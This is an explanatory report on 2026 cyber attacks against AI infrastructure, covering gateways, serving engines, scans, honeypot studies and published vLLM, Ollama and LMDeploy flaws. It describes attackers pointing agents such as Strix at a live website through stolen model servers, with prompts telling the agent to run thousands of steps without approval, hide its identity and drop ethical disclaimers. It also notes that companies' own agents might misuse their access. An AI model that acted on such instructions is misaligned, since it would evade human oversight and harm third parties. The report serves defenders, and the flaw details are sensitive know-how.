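# Cyber attacks on AI infrastructure in 2026: data centres, model-serving software and orchestration systems

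## The parts of AI infrastructure and what attackers want from them

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software that organisations use to train, store and run AI models. Data centres house servers with graphics processors (GPUs), which do the heavy computation. Model-serving software loads a model onto the GPUs and answers requests, gateways forward those requests, and schedulers divide the machines among jobs. A cyber attack on AI infrastructure targets these machines and programs. Tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden advice is a separate problem, although the two can overlap when a model can run commands.

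Businesses now commonly use such systems. The cloud security company Wiz estimates in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at an AI gateway, a document-retrieval platform and a workflow engine. All three products held credentials for other systems, but they had little else in common.

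### One request, from application to data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone receives requests, the computing zone contains the GPU servers, the storage zone keeps training data and models, and administrators run all of it from the management zone. The draft leaves out buildings, power and cooling, which NIST is covering in separate work.

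When an employee types a question into a company's chat assistant, the assistant sends it over the network with a key that identifies the assistant. The request often goes first to an AI gateway, a program that routes requests to many models and holds the access keys for them. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes how LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, handles a request. The gateway looks up the key, first in a fast cache and then in a database, and checks that the key's owner still has budget. It applies rate limits, picks a deployment of the model, rewrites the request in the format the model's provider expects, and sends it on. After the answer has been returned, the gateway records the spending.

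The assistant's key is a "virtual" key, which the gateway's operator issues and can limit to certain models. The operator's own master key has no such limit. According to LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works*, it gives administrator access, though budgets and some other checks still apply. The gateway also uses provider keys, which companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic issue and bill for. Microsoft found that a gateway may hold all of these keys, along with the password for its own database. Anyone who can run a command inside the gateway could therefore obtain them all.

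If the company runs the model itself, the request goes on to a cluster, a group of servers that administrators manage as one. Kubernetes, the usual software for this, starts and connects containers, which are packaged programs that each run in their own partition of a machine. Red Hat (2026) traced a request through llm-d, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes. A load balancer receives the request from the internet and passes it to a proxy, which holds it while querying a scheduler. The scheduler chooses among the running copies of the model based on the length of their queues and whether they have recently processed the same opening text. It returns the chosen copy's address to the proxy, which forwards the request there.

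This layer is designed to hold few credentials. The scheduler's identity can read the list of running copies but cannot create, change or delete anything, and the proxy has no access to the Kubernetes control interface. However, the layer accepts much of what callers send without checking it. In Red Hat's demonstration, the proxy listens for unencrypted traffic and the sample requests carry no key, so any authentication has to happen elsewhere. Where the operator has set up priorities, a client can move up the queue by naming one in its request.

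The copy of the model runs inside a model-serving engine, here vLLM, which loads the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) onto GPUs and generates the answer. It handles every prompt in readable form. An operator can set a key for it, but vLLM's *Security*, the developers' guide for operators, says the key protects only addresses with certain prefixes. Anyone who can reach the server's other addresses can use them without a key, including one that runs the model and others that pause all generation or update the weights. When a model needs several machines, the messages between them are unencrypted, and the machines don't check who sent them. The developers assume that a private network keeps strangers away from the ports that carry these messages, and they tell operators to put a filtering proxy in front of the rest.

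The next layer down is the GPU server. An intruder can reach below its operating system, because each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that administrators use to monitor the machine, restart it and replace its firmware. The BMC works independently of the operating system and sits on a separate management network. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, because malicious code in firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

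The orchestration layer schedules jobs and chains tasks together, outside the path a request takes. It includes Kubernetes; Ray, which spreads Python programs across many machines; and Kestra, a workflow engine. These systems often have access to cloud keys and database passwords because the tasks they run need them. Ray's *Security* states that "Ray faithfully executes code that is passed to it" and leaves it to the operator to keep untrusted code out.

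### What there is to gain

Computing time is the easiest thing to turn into money. An intruder installs a cryptominer, a program that earns cryptocurrency by doing calculations, and the victim pays the electricity or cloud bill. Microsoft found miners on both the gateway and the workflow engine. These miners ran on the server's ordinary processor, so these intruders were not after the expensive GPUs.

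Access to models is worth money too. LLMjacking is the use or resale of stolen model access while the account holder pays for it. Some attackers who got into Wiz's decoy gateways asked the model behind the gateway to name itself, which would help them decide whether the key was worth stealing. In October 2026, thieves put password-stealing code into a LiteLLM release. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, they began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models each account could use, Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

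Other credentials, such as database passwords and cloud keys, let an intruder move from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Those machines may hold customer data, but the AI system itself also holds plenty. Prompts pass through the gateway and the serving engine, and retrieval platforms supply the model with company documents. Guo and Tomlinson note that security and audit rules often require operators to log both prompts and answers. These logs help investigators after an attack, but an intruder who gets into them can read everything users typed.

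Model weights are the most valuable single target, because whoever copies them has the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes frontier weights as the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It lists three routes by which stolen weights could leave a data centre: the main network, the management network and covert channels. The files are very large, which gives defenders a chance to notice or slow the transfer. A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies.

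Some attackers may prefer to change a model or stop it. Anyone who can replace the weights or corrupt the training data can alter the model's answers for every user. Causing an outage takes less skill. Using the open vLLM address that pauses generation would be enough, as would sending a flood of requests that take a lot of computation to process. Guo and Tomlinson write that a single failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks.

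### Who the attackers are

Cryptominers and resellers of stolen access look for any open system they can make money from quickly. Extortion groups steal data or lock up systems and demand payment. Wiz reports that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks on LiteLLM.

States are usually considered the most likely to steal model weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a type of facility that could protect models against the most advanced state attackers, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also covers skilled insiders and the sabotage of training runs. Both describe threats that defenders should prepare for, but neither is evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

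In 2026 the list grew to include autonomous AI agents, in which a model plans and takes a series of steps with little or no human direction. Guo and Tomlinson write that outsiders can use agents to run whole attacks, and that a company's own agents, somewhat like human insiders, might misuse their access. It is hard to tell from the traces of an attack whether a person or a model carried it out. Microsoft saw neatly organised, well-commented attack code of the kind that language models tend to write, but declined to draw a conclusion about its author.

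### Flaws that keep coming back

A reported software flaw usually gets a CVE number, which is a public identifier, and often a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on a few properties, such as whether the attack works over a network, whether it needs a login or a click from the victim, and how much harm it does. It doesn't account for how many people run the software or leave it open to the internet.

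Ray is a plain example of **missing authentication**, where software doesn't check who is connecting. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), an entry in an open database of flaws, gives CVE-2023-48022 a score of 9.8. Anyone who can reach Ray's job service can submit a job containing any code. This allows remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Ray's maker, Anyscale, disputes the entry because its documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks. That is a fair point about design, but it doesn't protect operators who haven't read the documentation. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered an optional token login, which its developers present as an addition to the private network, not a replacement for it.

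**Server-side request forgery (SSRF)** means tricking a server into fetching an address the attacker chooses. For models that accept pictures, vLLM lets a user send a link instead of a file, and the server fetches whatever is at the link. If the link points to an internal address, the request comes from inside the network, which the attacker could not otherwise reach. LiteLLM also downloads pictures for providers that do not accept links, so gateway operators have a similar feature to watch.

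The metadata service is the most tempting internal address on a cloud machine, and vLLM's guide names it in its warning about SSRF. Programs query the service for information about the machine they run on, and it also issues temporary credentials that carry the machine's permissions in the cloud account. An attacker who gets a server to fetch that address, and can read the reply, may obtain those credentials. An intruder who already runs code on the machine can query the service directly. According to the security firm Security Arsenal, LiteLLM gateways commonly have permission to call cloud AI services, and often have more permissions than they need.

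**Unsafe deserialisation** can let an attacker run code on a machine that loads their data. To save a Python object or send it across a network, a program turns it into bytes, and another program later rebuilds it. Python's pickle format does this with a series of small instructions, which can include calling a function. Whoever wrote the file chose the function, and the receiving machine runs it during loading, before anybody has looked at the contents. Developers have long shared models as pickle files, so opening a model from a stranger can run code that the stranger chose.

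The same weakness can also occur in network traffic. OSV describes a flaw in a part of vLLM that passes cached results between servers. A malicious serialised message could give the sender control of the machine. The developers meant the port that receives these messages to be used only on a private network, but PyTorch, the library underneath, opened it on every network interface, whatever address the operator had chosen.

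**Container escape** means breaking out of a container into the machine that hosts it or into other containers. Sometimes the attacker exploits a flaw in the operating system. Often the operator has configured the container insecurely, for instance by giving it access to the control socket of Docker, the software that runs the containers. A program that can reach the socket can control Docker. In the Kestra break-in, Microsoft saw the intruder use the socket to read the settings of other containers, where many operators keep passwords.

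### Why AI systems differ from ordinary web servers

None of these flaws is unique to AI. But web server developers expect strangers to connect from the start, while much AI software was developed inside research clusters where everyone on the network was a colleague. PyTorch's developers left authorisation out of its distributed mode to make it faster, and vLLM's guide calls the resulting openness known and intentional. Wiz names Ollama, Langflow, Flowise and several other popular tools that ship without a login. These tools become exposed to attackers when somebody moves them to a cloud machine with a public address.

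The software also changes quickly, and its users update quickly. The tampered LiteLLM release was available for about two hours, during which the package was downloaded about 49,000 times, by Wiz's count as Martin reports it. The release may have reached fewer systems than that, because automated systems may download a package many times. Ten days later, Neely (2026) wrote in the commentary *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed it. Waiting a while before updating is not a complete solution, because Wiz finds that attackers often turn a fix into an attack as soon as it appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE number.

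GPUs are too expensive to leave idle, so operators share them among customers, which creates a boundary to defend on every shared machine. According to a Lava Labs analysis reported by SecurityWeek, hardware shortages are pushing some new data centres towards processors that isolate customers less well. Researchers have also attacked GPU memory directly, though so far only in the laboratory.

The most important difference between an AI gateway and an ordinary web application is probably the number of keys it holds. An attacker who breaks into an ordinary web application gets that application's secrets, while a gateway is designed to hold the keys for every model provider its operator uses. It may also hold cloud permissions and connections to internal tools. Microsoft advises operators to treat AI gateways as stores of their most sensitive secrets, but most people install open-source infrastructure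 software with far less care.

### Exposed, flawed, attacked, breached

Reports of "attacks on AI" mix several kinds of evidence, and the words for them are worth keeping apart.

| Term | Typical evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Internet scans | Can a stranger reach the system, and does it demand a login? |
| Flawed | Advisories and CVE entries | Does this version contain a mistake that an attacker could use? |
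| Attacked | Decoy servers and security sensors | What do people try against such systems? |
| Breached | Company notices and incident-response records | What did an intruder reach at a particular victim? |
| Possible in a laboratory | Research demonstrations | Can the attack work at all, under the researchers' conditions? |

A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the next. For example, an exposed server may hold nothing of value, and a firewall may protect a badly flawed one. A recorded attack may also not be the work of criminals. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes an SSRF campaign against decoy servers posing as Ollama, a popular serving engine, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025. The traffic came from 27 countries, but 99% of it had the fingerprint of a single tool. GreyNoise concluded that the senders were probably security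 researchers or bug bounty hunters.

Breach notices, such as those from the AI hosting companies Hugging Face and Fireworks, come closest to showing real harm, but there are few of them and the victim decides what to include. A company's records cover only its own systems, as Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* points out, so a notice can show what happened at one firm but not how often it happens elsewhere.

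## Internet scans and decoy servers

Most numbers in reports about attacks on AI infrastructure come from internet scans or decoy servers. A scan counts the servers that a stranger can reach over the internet. A decoy server, or honeypot, is a machine that researchers set up to look vulnerable so they can record what strangers do to it.

### How a scan finds a model server

A scanner tries to connect to millions of internet addresses and records which ones answer. Every program that accepts connections listens on a numbered port, and AI programs use well-known ones. Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, lists port 11434 for Ollama and 4000 for LiteLLM. Censys, a company that scans all 65,535 ports, found more than a quarter of the Ollama servers in its study *Ollama Drama* (2025) on other ports, so a scan of the usual port alone would have missed them. Censys suspects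 that some of their operators were trying to hide them.

An open port doesn't identify the program using it, so the scanner next looks for a banner, a short piece of text that does. Ollama has one address that returns its version and another that lists the installed models, and neither requires a login by default. Finally, the scanner sends a test prompt, often just "hi" or "hello". A reply proves that a stranger can use the model. If there is no reply, the server may require a login or may have taken too long to answer.

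Other researchers find servers by searching for domain names. Public logs record the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, along with the sites' domain names. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how the security company Intruder searched these logs for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or contained the name of a popular AI tool. The search found just over 2 million hosts with about a million services open to the internet. It missed every server that had an unrelated domain name or none at all.

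### How many servers are open

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from under 8,000 to about 300,000. The widely quoted figure of 175,000 comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys. The highest count appears in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory about a memory leak in Ollama. Two scans date from the second half of 2026, one by the security company Rapid7 and one by Mysterium VPN. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Rapid7 scan, and *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes the Mysterium VPN scan. Censys (2026) also counted the addresses that expose any of 43 AI tools, including Ollama.

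| Source | Period | What the number covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every address seen running Ollama at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Hosts running Ollama | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Ollama servers, by an unstated method | About 300,000 |
| Censys | July 2026 | Addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools | 294,000 |
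| Paganini, on Mysterium VPN's scan | September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

Much of the gap between SentinelLABS's count of 175,000 and Censys's 21,100 comes from the different lengths of their scans. SentinelLABS counted every address that appeared during 293 days of scanning, and 36% of them appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the sightings, close to the number Censys found in a single day. More than half of the hosts were on telecom companies' networks, including those of home internet providers. Home connections often change address, so the total may count the same machine several times.

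Decoys also inflate the counts. More than half of the hosts in the one-day snapshot belonged to a single Amazon network, and over 70% of the Amazon hosts ran at least 49 different services. At Hetzner, the next largest hosting company in the data, no host ran more than 26. Running dozens of unrelated services is rarely useful for an ordinary server, but it suits a decoy designed to attract every kind of attacker. Censys therefore removed all hosts with more than 45 services, which cut the count in half.

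Censys then sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Intruder sent the prompt "Hello" to some 5,200 Ollama servers, and 1,652 of them, or 31%, answered without asking for a login. That rate is higher than Censys's, but Intruder had found its servers by name and queried only those that listed a model. Cisco had reported a rate of 18% in September 2025. Intruder and Cisco sampled different servers, so their figures can't establish a trend, although Marr concludes from them that the problem is growing.

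In the same survey, the share of servers without a login varied by product. Intruder found over 12,000 installations of Open WebUI, a chat page for self-hosted models, and only 24 of them lacked a login. Of about 2,650 installations of Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, 92 lacked one. All of these servers are correctly called "exposed", but a stranger who finds one of the Open WebUI pages will nearly always face a password prompt. An open server can also give strangers access to more than the machine it runs on. Across all the Ollama servers, Intruder identified 518 models that passed requests on to well-known commercial models, presumably at the owner's expense.

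The figure of 300,000 is the hardest to accept. Cyera doesn't explain where it comes from, and two months later Censys found fewer addresses than that for all 43 AI tools combined. A total collected over many months or one that includes decoys could be that high, but neither would be the number of servers open to attack on a given day. The advisory also states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces when it starts, but SentinelLABS and Zenity Labs both report that by default it accepts connections only from its own machine, and that an operator has to change a setting to open it up.

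One company's repeated scans are better evidence of growth than a comparison between companies. Censys counted about 183,000 addresses with AI tools in October 2025, and the July 2026 figure was over 60% higher. In those nine months, the number of addresses with LiteLLM nearly doubled, and the number with Langflow, another workflow builder, grew by 169%. These are counts of reachable software, and some of the new addresses may well be decoys, since security companies were setting up more decoys in the same months.

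Mysterium VPN found an HTTP login in front of only 2% of the endpoints it identified, according to Paganini. The web server runs this check before it returns anything, so the figure may leave out tools that have their own login page. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), who have no scanning product to sell, report in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* that many servers let strangers perform critical operations without logging in, and that many used insecure connections.

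Rapid7 also looked for signs that strangers had already used the servers. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can add a model to it, and the model then appears in the public list. Rapid7 found entries it attributed to outsiders on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). Cornelißen reports that 3,091 servers had models with names such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys", in some cases followed by the server's own internet address. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address.

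Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, an Italian notice about the same scan, describes these names as artefacts that Rapid7 interpreted as evidence of unauthorised activity. That interpretation is reasonable because few owners would name a model after their own server's address. But the names don't show who added the models or why, and a researcher testing for open servers could leave the same names as an attacker. Outsiders may also have used the remaining 45%, since chatting with a model adds nothing to the list.

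### What visitors do at a decoy

A decoy records what people send to a server once they have found it, which a scan can't show. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains how the company built its network of imitation model servers, gateways and agents. It spread them over several cloud providers and regions, which helps to distinguish internet-wide scanning from targeted attacks. The difficult part was deciding how much to let attackers do. They can use an overly permissive decoy to harm other people, but they soon recognise an overly restricted one as a fake. Every decoy operator has to stop an attack at some point, so the record doesn't show what the attacker would have done next.

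GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign of server-side request forgery (SSRF) came from 62 IP addresses, peaked over Christmas and was probably the work of researchers. Ollama downloads models from whatever registry the user names, so the senders named their own server and waited for Ollama to contact it.

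The second, much larger campaign began on 28 December 2025. In eleven days, two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions and sent requests for more than 73 models. The requests used OpenAI's and Google's formats and covered models from every major developer. GreyNoise concluded that the aim was to find badly configured gateways that would give free access to commercial models.

The most common prompt in the data was "hi", which appeared 32,716 times. Other prompts asked how many states the United States has, or how many r's are in "strawberry". Such questions help a sender work out which model is answering and are unlikely to raise an alarm.

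The two addresses account for 88% of the sessions GreyNoise counts as attacks. The total of 91,403 sessions is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and it doesn't measure how many real servers they broke into. GreyNoise believes a professional group was building a list of targets, because its sensors had previously recorded the same two addresses trying to exploit more than 200 known software flaws. That history makes an innocent survey less likely, but it doesn't show what the senders did with the list.

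Zenity Labs saw much the same activity between 22 February and 3 June 2026. Its decoys received roughly 60,000 requests from 235 addresses just to check whether a server was online or which version it ran. About 1,000 addresses retrieved the lists of available models. A few machines again sent much of the traffic. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times, and another sent about 23,000 greetings to a LiteLLM gateway while trying 40 different keys. One of those keys was "sk-1234", a placeholder that some operators never replace. Wiz saw attackers use the same key on its decoy gateways.

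Zenity Labs accepts that researchers also use these techniques, but judges from the volume that the activity was broadly malicious. It adds that security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. Volume alone is weak evidence, since an automated university survey would also be large. The flags are stronger evidence, although these services may flag an address just because it scans a lot.

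The newest decoy study shows more clearly how few visitors do more than look. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 imitation LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Roughly three quarters of all requests only gathered information, for example by reading model lists or checking versions. Only about 6% of the addresses, or some 700, asked a model to generate anything.

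Many of these visitors probably don't know in advance whether a server runs AI software. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors internet threats, reviewed 14 days of logs from a small web host with a WordPress site and a few other pages. The logs contained the usual attempts to find passwords and configuration files, along with requests for model servers, settings files of AI assistants, and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The host had none of these. A company that finds such requests in its own logs can therefore conclude little more than that its server is reachable from the internet.

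### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, claim to have found the whole chain from the discovery of open model servers to the sale of access to them. They work for the AI security company Pillar, whose decoys imitated common configuration mistakes and recorded about 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026.

They describe the chain in three stages. Automated scanners, including public services such as Shodan and Censys, find open model servers. A validator then tests each server by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and assessing the quality of the answers. Finally, an online marketplace called "The Unified LLM API Gateway" sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. It used servers from a Dutch "bulletproof" host,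 a company that ignores complaints about its customers. The marketplace is one seller in a wider trade in stolen model access, much of which depends on stolen keys.

The evidence is strongest for the validator, whose tests Cohen and Fogel traced to a block of internet addresses that the marketplace also used. The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning on average, which suggests that the operators read the scan results or ran their own scanners. Only that timing connects the scanning to the testing and selling. The evidence they list does not include a decoy whose access was later offered for sale, so only the shared addresses connect the testing to the selling.

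The longer version of Cohen and Fogel's report gives the validator's address, which is one of the two behind GreyNoise's large campaign and sent 30,514 of that campaign's 80,469 sessions. The two companies therefore recorded some of the same activity, and adding their totals would count one operator twice. GreyNoise interpreted the activity as preparation for later break-ins, while Cohen and Fogel thought it was a reseller checking its stock. Both could be true, especially if several customers of the same host used the address.

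The longer version attributes the 35,000 sessions to three groups, although the headline could give the impression that they all belong to the marketplace. One group was looking for MCP servers, which can give an intruder a route from the model to files, databases and internal tools. This search made up 60% of the traffic by late January, and Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between it and the marketplace. They don't say how many of the sessions belong to the operation they named. Their average of 972 sessions a day fits 36 days of recording better than the 40 they report.

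The report attributes the marketplace to a person with the alias "Hecker", also known as Sakuya and LiveGamer101. The marketplace's administration page displayed the message "Hiii I'm Hecker". Its domain also shared name servers and email settings with another AI service, which others had publicly accused of flooding competitors with traffic. The message is decent evidence that someone using that alias ran the site, or wanted visitors to think so. The shared settings are weaker evidence, because the name servers belonged to Cloudflare, which assigns the same ones to many unrelated customers, and unrelated domains can have identical email settings. An alias also doesn't establish a legal identity, so "first attributed" in the report's title overstates the evidence.

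### Attack agents that run on other people's models

Zenity Labs describes how an attacker can use a stranger's open model server to run an AI agent. An agent consists of a program that holds the instructions and tools, and a model that decides what to do next, and the two can be on different machines. The attacker can run the program at home and enter the open server's address as the address of the model, without exploiting any software flaw. The server's owner pays for the computing, and the model's provider, if there is one, sees the owner's account rather than the attacker's.

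This arrangement lets whoever runs the server see an unusual amount, because the server keeps no memory between requests and the program has to send the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far every time. Zenity Labs could read all of this when three separate operators connected agents to its decoys. It places the cases between March and May 2026, but the dates it gives for them are all 19 or 20 March.

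In the most serious case, an operator directed Strix at the live website of a French auction house. Strix is an agent built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. The operator's 140,000-character prompt told the agent to work for at least 2,000 steps without asking for approval and to leave its name out of the traffic. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was directing the agent as it ran. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt before the agent could finish.

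The second operator connected HexStrike AI, an open-source package that lets a model control about 150 security tools, including ones for guessing passwords and attacking cloud accounts. The operator first checked which models were available and then sent the full list of tools, but gave the agent no target and never ran it. In the third case, someone used OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a LiteLLM decoy that accepted a placeholder key. The instructions described the agent as an "auditor" with full legal authorisation and forbade ethical disclaimers. Zenity Labs thinks the instructions were meant for reverse-engineering websites. All 18 requests contained only test messages such as "hello", and one accidentally revealed the user's GitHub username.

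So one of the three had an intended victim, and none is known to have harmed anyone. Zenity makes a stronger claim in its overview of the research, that attackers used exposed servers to attack live third parties, and doesn't mention there that the sensors stopped the Strix attempt. The company builds its product's detection rules from what the decoys record. GreyNoise, Pillar and Vectoral also sell protection against the kind of activity they report. These commercial interests are a reason to check what the companies mean by words like "attack", but not to doubt their logs, which only a company with many sensors could collect. Zenity counts nearly 10,000 attack attempts in its overview, far fewer than the 60,000 simple checks that its researchers classed as reconnaissance. GreyNoise would have called many of those checks attack sessions.

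The overview also describes people who only wanted a free model. One group had used up its credits with a paid provider and was sending the work of five cooperating agents to a decoy. Error messages showed that the group had set up its regular system to switch to the decoy whenever its usual provider failed.

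## Published flaws in model-serving software

Most visitors to the decoy servers used the software as designed, listing the models and sending a greeting. A software flaw can give a stranger much more, including other users' conversations or control of the machine, sometimes even when the server requires a login. Developers usually announce a flaw in an advisory on GitHub, and public databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republish the details. An advisory is good evidence that a flaw exists, because the developers have normally confirmed it, but it is rarely evidence of an attack.

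The four flaws described first affect three serving engines: vLLM, Ollama and LMDeploy. In each case the engine trusted something a caller had sent.

### A video that takes over a vLLM server

Some models can answer questions about a video. The caller sends a link, and vLLM downloads the video and uses two widely used libraries, OpenCV and FFmpeg, to turn it into pictures. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an entry in the company's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker can combine two flaws in this process to run commands on the server.

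The first mistake is that vLLM returned the image library's error messages to callers. When a caller sends an invalid image, the message contains the address of an object in the server's memory. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory won't know which addresses to target. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak reduces the number of addresses an attacker has to try from 4 billion to about eight.

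The second mistake is a buffer overflow in the decoder for JPEG2000, an image format. A buffer is memory that a program reserves for data of a certain size. A malicious video makes the decoder write past the end of its buffer and overwrite whatever comes next. The overflow alone would probably just crash the server, but the leaked address lets the attacker choose what to overwrite and take control.

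The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10 and affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. Setting a key doesn't stop the attack, because one of the addresses that accept such requests processes them before checking the key. The flaw affects only servers that offer a video model, which the headline of OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* leaves out. OX Security mentions more than three million downloads of vLLM a month, but downloads don't measure how many servers run vLLM or how many of those offer a video model.

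An earlier fix removed memory addresses from error messages in vLLM's OpenAI-compatible interface, but the Anthropic-compatible interface still leaked them. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) gives this leak a severity score of only 5.3, and version 0.23.1rc0 fixed it. The leak can't give an attacker control of a server by itself, but it would make another memory flaw easier to exploit.

### A tensor that vLLM loads without checking

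vLLM normally receives a prompt as text and converts it into numbers. Some applications do the conversion themselves and send vLLM a tensor, a grid of numbers. If most of the numbers are zero, the application can send a "sparse" tensor, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. vLLM then expands the list into the full grid.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) explains that PyTorch, the library that does the expansion, doesn't check by default whether positions lie inside the grid, and vLLM didn't check either. A position outside the grid makes the server write to memory outside the tensor, which can crash vLLM and may let the sender run code. The advisory presents running code only as a possibility, whereas the one for the video flaw describes running commands as the result.

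The flaw affects versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. Its severity score of 8.8 assumes the attacker has some basic access, such as a valid key, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the vulnerable route as open to callers without a login. Removing the access requirement would raise the score to 9.8 under the same formula.

Version 0.11.1 switched the feature off by default instead of correcting the loading code, so operators who switched it back on were still vulnerable to crashes, according to an advisory reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*. The developers then added the missing check, but used a setting that applies to the whole program. If a request contains two tensors, vLLM may load them at the same time, and the first load to finish can turn the check off while the other is still running. Rapid7 lists this as a separate flaw, CVE-2026-73557,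 which version 0.26.0 fixed.

### A model file that copies Ollama's memory

Ollama lets users upload a model and convert its numbers to a different precision, usually to make the model smaller. A model file in the GGUF format begins with a header that includes the size of each tensor. Ollama did not check these sizes against the data in the file. If the header listed a million numbers and the file contained far fewer, Ollama kept reading into neighbouring memory and copied what it found there into the new model.

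Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, named it "Bleeding Llama" and demonstrated it on a server with three other users. The copied memory contained those users' prompts, the operator's instructions to other models and the machine's environment variables, where operators often keep keys. Ollama can also upload a model to an address the user names, which lets the attacker collect the copied memory. The attack takes three requests, none of which needs a login. Ollama is written in Go, a language that normally stops a program when it tries to read past the end of a buffer. Cyera traced the flaw to the one place where the developers had bypassed that protection.

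Unlike the vLLM flaws, this one doesn't let an attacker run code, although a stolen key may give access to other systems. It affects every version before 0.17.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* rates it 9.1 under CVSS version 3, and NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* lists 8.8 under version 4. The 9.1 score is based on a serious effect on the server's availability, but Red Hat's comment describes the effect as limited.

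The NVD record confirms that Ollama is closed to the network by default, but a new user can easily end up with an open server. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoys for AI servers, reports that Ollama's documented setup for several users makes it listen on every network interface. Cyera's example of a company with 10,000 employees sharing one Ollama server is plausible even if the server can't be reached from the internet, because any employee or intruder on the office network could send the three requests.

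The announcement came long after the fix. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February but asked Cyera to obtain the CVE number itself. Cyera applied to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, and still had no number on 26 April. It then applied to Echo, another organisation that can assign CVE numbers, and received one in two days. According to Borecraft, a technical website, Ollama released version 0.17.1 on 25 February without labelling it a security update. For more than two months, users had no particular reason to install it, while anyone who compared the old and new code could have found the flaw. Cyera had warned Ollama about this the day after the fix.

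### A picture link that reaches LMDeploy's internal network

LMDeploy, a serving engine from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has far fewer followers on GitHub than vLLM or Ollama. Like vLLM, it downloads images from links that callers supply. GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), a copy of the developers' advisory, describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw. LMDeploy never checked whether a link pointed to an internal address, so a caller could use the server to reach databases on the same machine or the cloud's metadata service. By default, LMDeploy also listened on every network interface and accepted requests without a key.

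Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw, which affects all versions before 0.12.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* lists a score of 7.5, lower than the other three because the attacker can read data but can't change it or stop the server.

LMDeploy 0.12.3 rejects links to internal addresses but checks only the address in the original link, so an attacker can link to an outside server that redirects LMDeploy to an internal address. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) reports that this worked in every version up to 0.14.0. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the redirect flaw at 8.6 on the older CVSS scale, above the 7.5 for the flaw it brings back.

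| Flaw | Vulnerable versions | CVSS score | What the first fix missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, video (CVE-2026-22778) | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 9.8 | The address leak in a second interface, until 0.23.1rc0 |
| vLLM, tensor (CVE-2025-62164) | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | 8.8 | The unchecked loading itself; attackers could get round a later check until 0.26.0 |
| Ollama, model file (CVE-2026-7482) | Before 0.17.1 | 9.1 | – |
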